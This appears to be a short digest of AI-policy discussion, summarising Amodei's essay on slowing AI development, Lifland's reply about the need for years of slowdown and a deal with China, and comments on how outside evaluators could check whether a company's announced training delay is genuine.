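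In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

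A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have planned to spend those weeks on other work anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. These evaluators could check the original training schedule. They could also check whether the "higher standard" Amodei describes was written down before the delay began, and whether the model meets it when training starts in January.
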